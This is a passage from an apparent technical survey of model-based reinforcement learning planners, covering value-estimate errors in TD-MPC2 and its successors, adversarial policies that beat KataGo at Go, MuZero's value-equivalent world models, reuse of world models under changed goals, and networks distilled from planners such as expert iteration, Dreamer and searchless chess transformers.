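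Two of the six states end the episode, and the agent overrates one of them. The agent knows the rewards along the way and plans one step ahead. When it starts on the left, planning leads it to the best result, a reward of 10. It never visits the overrated state, so its estimate of that state stays wrong. When the agent later starts on the right, the same estimate leads it to the worse ending. A greedy agent, which follows its value estimates, would have gone to the overrated state first and corrected the error.

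In TD-MPC2, training can also create such errors. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values, including actions whose values are high only by mistake. The target r + γ · Q(s′, p(s′)) copies these mistaken values into the estimates for earlier states. Real experience with these actions would correct the values, but the planner chooses what the agent executes and may rarely choose the same actions as the policy. To limit overestimates, TD-MPC2 trains five Q-networks and computes each target from the lower of two chosen at random. This helps only if at least one of the two estimates is not too high.

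Lin and colleagues also argue that the errors accumulate from one round of training to the next. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the gap between the planner's performance and the policy's. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the gap could grow about 66-fold in a single round under this bound, even before adding any new error. The bound, which they call quite loose, allows errors to accumulate but doesn't show that they do, so their measurements are better evidence.

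### How large the errors are

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Numbers the agent sets at each step | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | more than 30 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
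| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An overestimate of 2,159% means the network predicted nearly 23 times the reward the policy went on to earn. The percentage may be this high partly because a policy that soon falls over earns little reward, so any error is large relative to it. Even with planning, TD-MPC2 scored only 196 on the running task in Boyalakuntla and colleagues' comparison. The benchmark's threshold for a good result is 700.

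The percentages also don't directly measure the harm to planning. If V were too high by the same amount everywhere, the planner's choices would not change. If V were 23 times too high everywhere, end states would keep their ranking, but rewards within the horizon would count for even less. The worst errors are uneven and make a bad state look better than a good one.

This may help explain why TD-MPC2 performs well on some tasks where it overestimates heavily. Lin and colleagues credit planning instead, because their analysis shows that looking H steps ahead reduces the dependence on V to at most γ^(H−1) times that of a greedy policy. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, however, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

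Ye and Elsheikh used a different measure. They ran the planner, recorded 50 states along its path, then reset the simulator to each state and ran the planner from there 50 times. They took the average of the 50 returns from each state as its true value. Their percentages are average absolute errors, so overestimates and underestimates both increase them. The table shows the results for the humanoid running task after different numbers of training steps.

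| Method | 0.4 million | 1.2 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 82.4% | 54.6% | 75.9% |
| BOOM | 69.3% | 59.0% | 29.4% |
| DPMPC | about 51% | 6.5% | 6.8% |

BMPC's final figure varied widely across its three training runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The 2,159% and 6.8% figures are not directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues measured estimation error against the policy's return, while Ye and Elsheikh measured total error against the planner's return. Ye and Elsheikh also did not include TD-MPC2 in their value comparison.

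The errors were much smaller on a task in which a simulated dog had to run. After four million steps, they were about 1% for DPMPC, 5% for BMPC and 10% for BOOM. Earlier in training, BMPC had been the most accurate of the three.

### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

All the methods in that table reduce the mismatch by making the policy behave more like the planner. Lin and colleagues' method, TD-M(PC)², does this with fewer than ten lines of new code. It still trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values but adds a penalty for actions that the planner would have been unlikely to choose. Lin and colleagues reject an earlier approach that constrained the planner instead, because it limits exploration. TD-M(PC)² more than doubled TD-MPC2's average performance on a group of humanoid tasks. A variant that ignored Q-values and only copied the planner did nearly as well on the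 two tasks they tried, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping the policy to actions that the agent has experience with.

In BMPC, the method from *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, the planner improves on the policy's proposals, and the policy learns to imitate the planner by matching its distribution over actions. The improved policy then gives the planner better proposals. The planner's stored decisions go out of date as the agent improves, but planning again for every training example would take too long. BMPC therefore periodically replans only a few stored states and saves the results for reuse. It replans 0.8% of its training samples, compared with 99% or more in some earlier systems, and learns about as efficiently.

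*Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan et al., 2025) presents BOOM, which combines the two aims. It trains its policy both to choose actions with high estimated value and to make the planner's actions likely, giving more weight to those with a high expected return.

BMPC and BOOM both describe the policy's actions with a normal distribution, which has a single peak. Ye and Elsheikh point out that the distribution of a planner's actions can have several. In their example, an agent can swing up a pendulum by pushing hard in either direction. From one state, their planner pushed one way in 52% of runs and the other way in 48%, and never chose anything in between. A normal distribution fitted to these actions would peak near the middle, where the returns are lowest. The same problem arises when an agent can pass a table on the left or the right.

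DPMPC instead uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action through many small corrections and can represent a distribution with several peaks. For each stored state, it keeps the results of up to two planning runs and periodically refreshes some of them. It trains the policy on actions drawn from these results, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated value. On seven humanoid tasks, its average return was 12% higher than BOOM's, 57% higher than BMPC's and 131% higher than TD-MPC2's. Training on the running task took 19 hours, compared with 40 for BOOM and 11 for TD-MPC2.

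The results do not establish that the extra peaks made V more accurate, because the three methods also differ in how they train their values and policies. When Ye and Elsheikh gave DPMPC a normal distribution and changed nothing else, it performed much worse on the running task, but they report no value errors for that version. Another kind of network, whose actions mostly formed two clusters, also did badly, so a policy can have more than one peak and still be a poor match for the planner.

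Other researchers leave some of the error in place and try to limit its effects. Boyalakuntla and colleagues lower the value of an end state when the Q-networks' estimates of it differ. Together with longer targets and extra weight on successful episodes, this raised the average score on a difficult balancing task from 98 to 387 and on a hurdles task from 199 to 466, though results varied widely between training runs. The score on the running task fell from 852 to 658. Spieler and Behnke also penalise differences between estimates, at every step of the plan as well as at the end. However, networks trained on the same data can share an error, and the penalty then fails to detect it. The penalty also makes the agent favour familiar states, even though its reward function does not include that preference.

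None of these methods makes V respond to a new goal. They all aim to predict how much training reward the agent will collect, and their developers judge them by that reward. In the two-room example, V already had the correct values for an agent that chose its doors perfectly, yet the planner still went left after the swap. Alignment can even bias the planner further toward the old goal, because the policy that proposes candidates now copies a planner that was pursuing it.

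### Go positions that KataGo misjudges

AlphaZero-style programs have no fixed horizon, but each simulation stops when it reaches a new position and uses a value estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game. In Go, the rules give the program an exact model of what each move does to the board, and the goal never changes. Large mistakes must therefore come from the learned networks or from too little search.

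In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

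The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The second exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture.

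The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Against KataGo without the passing rule, its win rate fell as KataGo searched more:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Search helps when it reaches the capture, because the model then simulates the loss of the ring. A simulation that stops earlier returns another confident estimate from the same network. The policy prior may add to the problem by steering the search away from the moves that save or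 capture the ring.

People can also exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program.

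### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% at 100,000.

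Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, to test whether KataGo's convolutional design was responsible for the weakness. Convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring points, so they might judge a group of stones by local features and miss that a large ring is in danger.

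| Defence | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These adversaries all used some form of ring. Another adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

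The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against the resulting network at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Training against a known attack took little compute. But the networks failed to generalise from the rings they had seen to slightly different ones, which people find no harder to handle.

The transformer result suggests that the convolutional design is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that its opponent never exploits. They describe the network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which combines convolutional and transformer designs, as more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

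KataGo also misjudges some positions that no adversary has prepared. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on endgame puzzles that a solver can solve exactly. On 22 difficult puzzles from a book, its strong network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 simulations. Performance improved with larger searches at first, then declined. In one puzzle, KataGo gave every move, including the winning one, less than a 40% chance of winning, and after 25,600 simulations it was spending nearly all its visits on a losing move. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 simulations but later switched to a losing one.

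These puzzles are unusually hard, and many are decided by half a point. When KataGo played out a larger collection of easier endgames against the solver, it kept its winning position in 90.8% of them. Its values are accurate enough for superhuman play in ordinary games, so its large errors elsewhere are hard to anticipate.

### Whether a value estimate already evaluates outcomes

A defender of these planners can reply that V does not bypass outcome evaluation. Reward is the utility function given step by step, and V estimates its total, so the agent has done part of the evaluation in advance. Hansen and colleagues describe TD-MPC2's model as predicting outcomes, by which they mean total rewards. Similarly, a planner with a perfect terminal cost F would need to look only one step ahead.

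This reply is correct if the reward function is the one V learned from, the policy V describes is the one that will act after the horizon, the end state resembles states covered in training, and the environment still works as it did then. Under these conditions, an accurate V gives each plan the same score as a full prediction would, and the planner meets the separation condition. TD-MPC2 probably comes close to this on simple tasks such as Hopper-Stand. The condition on the policy is harder to meet in the humanoid tasks, and the condition on familiar states is harder to meet in the KataGo positions with rings.

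Better training for the same goal can remove the other two conditions, but not the condition on reward. The planner does not predict what happens after the horizon, so it has no outcomes there to which it can apply a new utility function. A correct value estimate for the old goal helps only to the extent that the new goal favours the same states.

Engineers can soften this restriction by training an agent for several goals. The large version of TD-MPC2 feeds a learned code for the current task into all five of its networks, including the Q-network. Changing the code switches the agent to another of its 80 tasks without retraining. The code selects among value estimates the agent has already learned, so a task outside the 80 still needs a new code and further training.

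BMPC computes its value targets inside the world model, from predicted states and rewards, instead of using the rewards recorded at the time. An engineer could therefore, in principle, replace the reward predictor and retrain V and the policy on stored states, without any new experience of the world. V would then reflect the new goal for outcomes beyond the planning horizon. But the retrained V and policy could be only as good as the model's predictions in the states that matter for the new goal, and the model was trained on data that the agent gathered while pursuing the old one.

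## World models shaped by reward and by the agent's own behaviour

An engineer could remove a policy prior, a pruning rule or a value estimate and plan with the remaining world model. The result would be close to the ideal planner only if the model predicted whatever the current goal depends on. But many planners train their model to predict rewards for an earlier goal, using experience collected by an earlier policy. The old goal and habits then shape the model's predictions of consequences, and changing the search cannot remove their influence.

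### MuZero's three functions

MuZero plans with the tree search described earlier, but it has to learn the rules of its world. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the model from three functions:

- The representation function turns the observations so far, such as recent screens of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
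- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value estimate.

The search applies the representation function once, at the root, and the other two functions each time it adds a position to the tree. To train them, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes its start and feeds in the next five actions that the agent took. It then adds up the errors over these steps:

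loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the observed reward uₖ with the predicted reward rₖ. The second compares the value estimate vₖ with a target zₖ, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, a sum of later rewards plus a search estimate. The third compares the prior pₖ with the search's visit shares πₖ. The last penalises large network weights θ.

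This loss does not compare the hidden state with the next observation or with the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and his coauthors left out these comparisons deliberately, so that the model would not use capacity on irrelevant detail. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

However, all three targets depend on the reward. This includes the visit shares, because the search favours actions that it predicts will lead to reward. In a world without rewards, a model that returned the same hidden state after every action would predict every reward and value perfectly.

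### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Take a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number. The Bellman update computes a new number for each state s:

(T_π v)(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)

where π chooses the action a and the model determines the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

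Small sets of policies and functions leave most of the model undetermined. In a world with 100 states, a model needs 99 free probabilities to describe where one action leads from one state, and matching a single function supplies only one equation for them. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow, until only the true model remains when the sets include all policies and all functions. They suggest that MuZero outperforms its predecessors because its loss covers many policies and functions, so it may also discard less than a model fitted to a single value function.

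### Two routes merged into one

A robot can deliver a parcel through a hall or across a garden. Both routes take two steps and earn a reward of 1 on delivery, and once the robot is on a route it can only continue. The garden route crushes a bed of flowers, but this does not affect the reward.

A full model has five states: the start, the hall, the garden, "delivered, flowers intact" and "delivered, flowers crushed". A smaller model has three: the start, "on the way" and "delivered". If γ is 0.9, both models give the start a value of 0.9 under every policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) studies models that get every policy's value right in this way. Any such model is enough to plan optimally under the original reward.

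The engineer now gives crushed flowers a utility of −5. In the full model, the hall still scores 0.9 and the garden scores 0.9 × (1 − 5) = −3.6. The smaller model has no state for crushed flowers that the engineer can penalise. Penalising "delivered" instead would lower both routes' scores equally, so they would tie however long the planner searched. An AlphaZero-style search would then follow its prior, and might well go through the garden.

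The smaller model gives wrong updates only for functions that assign different numbers to states it has merged, either the hall and the garden or the two delivered states. If training had included the function that assigns 1 to crushed flowers and 0 to everything else, the model would have had to distinguish the two delivered states. The functions used in training therefore determine which goals the model can serve later. A real network may preserve information about the flowers anyway, since MuZero's loss permits merging but does not require it, but the engineer would still have to find that information in the hidden state.

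A model shaped by reward can also lose information about chance. MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, without probabilities. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can still predict expected values one step ahead in a random environment. For door L in the two-door example, which leads to coffee with probability 0.8, the model needs only a hidden state with a value of 0.8. If the value of coffee changes, nothing in that state indicates what the state's new value should be.

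A probabilistic model might not keep this information either, because MuZero's loss is lower for models that are too certain. If the model samples its next state, the expected loss includes the variance of the sampled values. For a correct model of door L, that variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.8 has no variance, so its loss is lower. Voelcker and colleagues remove this bias by drawing several samples and subtracting their estimated variance, which clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoid tasks.

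A value-equivalent model can fail even when only the agent's attitude to risk changes. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example with a safe action and a gamble. Repeating the gamble yields a total anywhere between −2 and 2, with an average of 0, and an equivalent model can replace it with a certain 0. An agent that subtracts the variance from the average should score the gamble at −1.33 and avoid it, but in the model both actions score 0. A model that matches the whole distribution of returns works for any attitude to risk, although learning one exactly is impractical. Such a model could still merge the hall and the garden, because both routes always earned exactly 1.

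### Testing MuZero's model on unfamiliar plans

A value-equivalent model should at least evaluate plans correctly under the reward it was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three deterministic environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total discounted reward from carrying out a sequence of actions in the real environment with the model's prediction for that sequence.

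For the agent's own behaviour, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones, even within the number of steps used in training. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

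Another experiment used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. A planner with such a model may fail to recognise a better policy even if its search finds one.

To see how much this limits planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that the value network could not make up for the model's errors. They ran the search with the learned prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

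| Environment | Agents | Training steps | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | Partly successful, far below the true model | Better than the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1 million | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

The gains in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander appeared only with enough simulations and were small compared with those from planning in the true environment. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also measured the model's error along the paths that the search simulated, and found that it was smaller with the learned prior than with the uniform one. So besides saving time, the prior keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

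Removing the prior from MuZero would therefore remove one bypass of outcome evaluation, but it would also send the search to where the model's predictions are worst, so the result would not be a clean planner. A change of goal makes this problem more serious, since the new goal may call for actions that the agent seldom took under the old one. AlphaZero avoids the problem because it searches with the true rules of the game.

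Results from Go are more favourable to the learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it did as well as a search with the true rules. But the prior and the value network both guided that search, so it did not test the model on moves that the prior would have excluded. Jinke He and colleagues also worked at a much smaller scale than DeepMind, and they warn that their conclusions may not apply to planners with additional training losses.

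### Predictions that depend on the old policy

A model can also be accurate about everything the agent has experienced and still mislead it, if the model's predictions depend on what the agent used to do. Suppose an agent can either enter a kitchen, where it can take coffee or tea, or go to a machine that sells juice. Coffee is worth 1, tea 0.5 and juice 0.7. The agent takes coffee on 95% of its visits to the kitchen and tea on the rest. A model that predicts two steps ahead from the first action alone will learn that entering the kitchen leads to coffee with probability 0.95.

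If someone swaps the values of coffee and tea, the two-step model scores the kitchen at 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525, and the agent goes to the juice machine. A one-step model predicts that entering the kitchen leads to the kitchen and that taking tea leads to tea, so planning with it gives the kitchen a score of 1. The two-step model's score is lower because its prediction of what follows entering the kitchen includes the agent's old preference for coffee.

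*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) identifies this dependence on the training policy as one of four reasons why planners fail to adapt. The problem also affects a model stored as a simple table, so it is not specific to neural networks.

MuZero's model avoids the kitchen problem because it receives every action in the sequence. But it does not receive the observations in between, which the agent's past actions depended on. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. Going to the forest and hugging whichever bear is there earns 0.5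 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average.

Suppose the agent has hugged 95% of the teddies it met and 5% of the grizzlies. In its records, 95% of hugs were with teddies, so the model predicts 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925 for going to the forest and hugging. If staying at home were worth 0.6, the agent would still go to the forest, although even the best policy there (hug teddies, run from grizzlies) earns only 0.5. It would make this mistake even if it had hugged teddies only three times as often as grizzlies, since the prediction would still be 0.625.

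The model has learned what usually happens when the agent hugs, but planning requires knowing what would happen if it hugged without regard to which bear was there. More data from the same policy does not help. Rezende and colleagues address this by giving the model a variable that lies between what the agent sees and what it does, such as the probabilities its policy assigned to each action. Once the model accounts for this variable, the action carries no further information about which bear was there. The problem does not arise in deterministic games like Go played against a known sequence of moves, because the agent's actions determine what it will see.

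### What else a model can learn to predict

The obvious way to make the model keep more information about the world is to train it on more than rewards. The crushed flowers example is a simple way to test the main options.

| What the model learns to predict | Example | Does the loss preserve the flowers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, value and policy | MuZero | No |
| Reward, value and its own next representation | TD-MPC2 | No |
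| Reward and the next image | PlaNet | Yes, if they noticeably affect the image |
| Its own next representation, without reward | V-JEPA 2-AC | Only if the encoder preserves them |

The second row describes a consistency loss, which several successors of MuZero have added. It compares the state predicted by the dynamics function with the encoder's representation of the next real observation. An encoder that represents the hall and the garden identically satisfies this loss perfectly, so the loss alone would not make the encoder distinguish them. But it gives the model something to learn before the agent has found any reward, and in practice it may preserve many details by accident.

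Predicting images has its own drawback, because much of an image may be irrelevant or unpredictable. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models (2026)* compared predicting future observations with predicting future representations, using the same network on a simulated moving point. Predicting representations became more advantageous as the observations got noisier and the goal took more planning steps to reach.

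Without rewards or images to predict, however, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same representation. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) argues that a model must both prevent this collapse and make distances between representations useful for planning. Its model predicts how far each action moves the representation and spreads the representations out. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) also trains its model on recordings without rewards, and introduces the goal, as an image, only when planning begins. The choice of recordings still shapes these models, but goals and rewards do not.

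### Task performance and reuse

Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models, which are specialised for one reward, with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. On three simple tasks, including balancing a pole, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. If the robot's model had room for only three states, representing the flowers would have meant leaving out something that affected delivery.

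With larger networks, extra prediction targets can improve performance on the original task. When Voelcker and colleagues trained a model to match expected values, they found that a consistency loss was necessary for more than trivial performance on humanoid tasks. So making a model more reusable doesn't necessarily reduce its performance on the original task.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, tested whether a world model learned for one goal could be reused for another. They trained agents to reach one goal in four navigation environments and one box-pushing game, then moved the goal to the opposite side. DreamerV3, an agent that reconstructs images and trains its policy inside its world model, received its old experience relabelled with the new rewards. It trained a new reward predictor and policy with its world model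 fixed, but adapted in none of the five environments. When it could also retrain the world model, it succeeded only in the smallest environment.

This is weaker evidence against DreamerV3's world model than it looks, because the agent had not reliably learned the original task in two of the five environments. Removing image reconstruction made training much worse, so reconstruction was also helping with the original goal.

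Tamassia and colleagues' alternative adds named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and lets the model predict reward only from them. An engineer can then replace the reward function by hand, without training a new predictor. With a tree search of 256 expansions per step and no further training, the agent reached the new goals in 75.6% of 135 trials, compared with 79.3% for the same search in a perfect simulator. Most failures involved distant goals, which the search often missed even with perfect predictions. The added properties also made learning the original task faster and more stable in most environments.

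The swap is reliable only if the new goal uses the same properties and someone labels them during training. When the labels covered only a few important locations, success fell to 69.6%. If the delivery robot's properties recorded only the parcel's position, an engineer could change the address but could not make the robot protect the flowers.

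## Policies that copy the planner and act without it

Every planner described so far scores some predicted outcomes before it acts, even if a policy prior picks the candidates and a value estimate supplies most of the score. Other designs plan only during training. Afterwards, a network maps each observation directly to an action without scoring outcomes, so at decision time only the bypass remains in the graph of beliefs, utility function, scores and action.

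The main reason to train a network to copy a planner is speed. V-JEPA 2-AC needs 16 seconds to plan one movement of a robot arm, which would be too slow to keep a walking robot upright. A network trained to copy the planner can produce an action in a single pass.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the basic training loop expert iteration. It pairs a slow planner, the expert, with a fast network, the apprentice:

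1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it favours.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to these records.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches, and the loop repeats.

AlphaZero learns its prior this way, and DeepMind arrived at the method independently. BMPC's policy also imitates its planner, though the planner still chooses the actions. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same loop. The expert improves the decision in one position at a time, and the apprentice extends the improvement to unsearched positions.

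Anthony and colleagues tested the loop on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their first expert was a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. After learning from about 400,000 of its decisions, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%.

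An apprentice policy can be trained to copy either the planner's chosen move or the share of search visits that each move received. Both versions predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). Visit shares show when the planner found two moves nearly as good, so training penalises the apprentice less for confusing them. They record how the planner ranked the moves, but not which outcomes it expected or how it valued them.

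### Dreamer

Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, keeps the learned world model but drops the search, in which PlaNet predicts 120,000 steps for every decision. Dreamer uses the model to train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward.

Dreamer trains its actor on short imagined trajectories that start from states the agent has recorded. At each step, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state and reward. The critic estimates the reward beyond the end of the trajectory. Training then makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it encodes what it observes and runs the actor, without comparing alternative actions.

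Dreamer therefore trains its actor directly on the predicted outcomes of the actor's own choices, with no expert to copy. It finishes scoring these outcomes before the agent faces the decision.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents the latest version, Dreamer 4. Its world model first learns from videos and recorded actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this data as 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, without rewards. The second stage adds an input that identifies the task, a reward model, and a policy that begins by imitating the players. The third stage improves the policy in imagination, without further real experience.

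This avoids one problem from the previous section because the model learns its first predictions before any reward can shape them. In principle, an engineer could also supply a new reward model and repeat the last stage without returning to the game, but DreamerV3 failed to adapt when Tamassia and colleagues tried something similar. Until someone retrains the actor, it keeps pursuing the old reward.

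### LeCun's slow and fast modes

The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that can act with or without planning. In the slow mode, Mode-2, it plans by model-predictive control. In the fast mode, Mode-1, a policy module A turns the perceived state s directly into an action, A(s).

LeCun includes both modes partly for speed and partly because the agent has a single world model, which can serve only one task at a time, but can run several policy modules at once. The agent therefore plans a task in Mode-2 and trains a policy module to reduce the difference between its output A(s) and the action the planner chose. LeCun describes the skill as "compiled" into the module, which can then act alone or supply the starting sequence for later planning.

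The cost of a state has a fixed part and a trainable part:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

The designer builds in the intrinsic costs ICᵢ, which cover conditions such as physical damage, a low battery or dangerous heat. They can also include social drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant. The trainable costs TCⱼ form the critic, which learns from stored states and the intrinsic costs that followed them, so it is a value estimate with the sign reversed. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the current task.

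LeCun wants the intrinsic costs to be immutable so that learning cannot make the agent drift towards bad behaviour. This is a sensible precaution for Mode-2, though the configurator could still switch off a fixed cost if it can set the cost's weight to zero. Immutability does much less for Mode-1, where the policy module chooses the action without using the cost. The agent still computes the cost of its current state and stores it for later training.

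Suppose a kitchen robot has compiled a route past a stove that was always off, and one day the stove is on. In Mode-2, the robot would predict the heat, assign it a high cost and go around. In Mode-1, it goes around only if its training happened to cover hot stoves. Otherwise, it keeps going even though its intrinsic cost rises as the designer intended.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, copied a planner on a much larger scale. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, a computation that would take one machine about 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move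 and picks the highest, without considering the opponent's replies.

In blitz (fast games) on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons: people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In a separate tournament among programs, the network was again rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish used to train it.

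Ruoss and colleagues call an online rating of 2895 grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that term for networks of this kind, with good reason. Online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a 5–0 win for a Leela Chess Zero network, but against an opponent rated only a little over 2100.

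The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's labels gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, so the network could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also had no record of its earlier moves and could alternate between two winning plans without completing one. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues brought some of the planner's search back into the games. When the network rated its top five moves all above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

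### How much strength survives without search

Several programs have ratings both for the network alone and for the same network with search.

| Program | Game | Network alone | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
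| Braun's network | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings, both from Ruoss and colleagues, are on the same scale. The AlphaGo Zero figures come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The 2,130-point gap between the full AlphaGo Zero system and its raw network implies that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 between them, if the scale is accurate for gaps that large. The raw network is still strong. It rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used 176 graphics cards to search.

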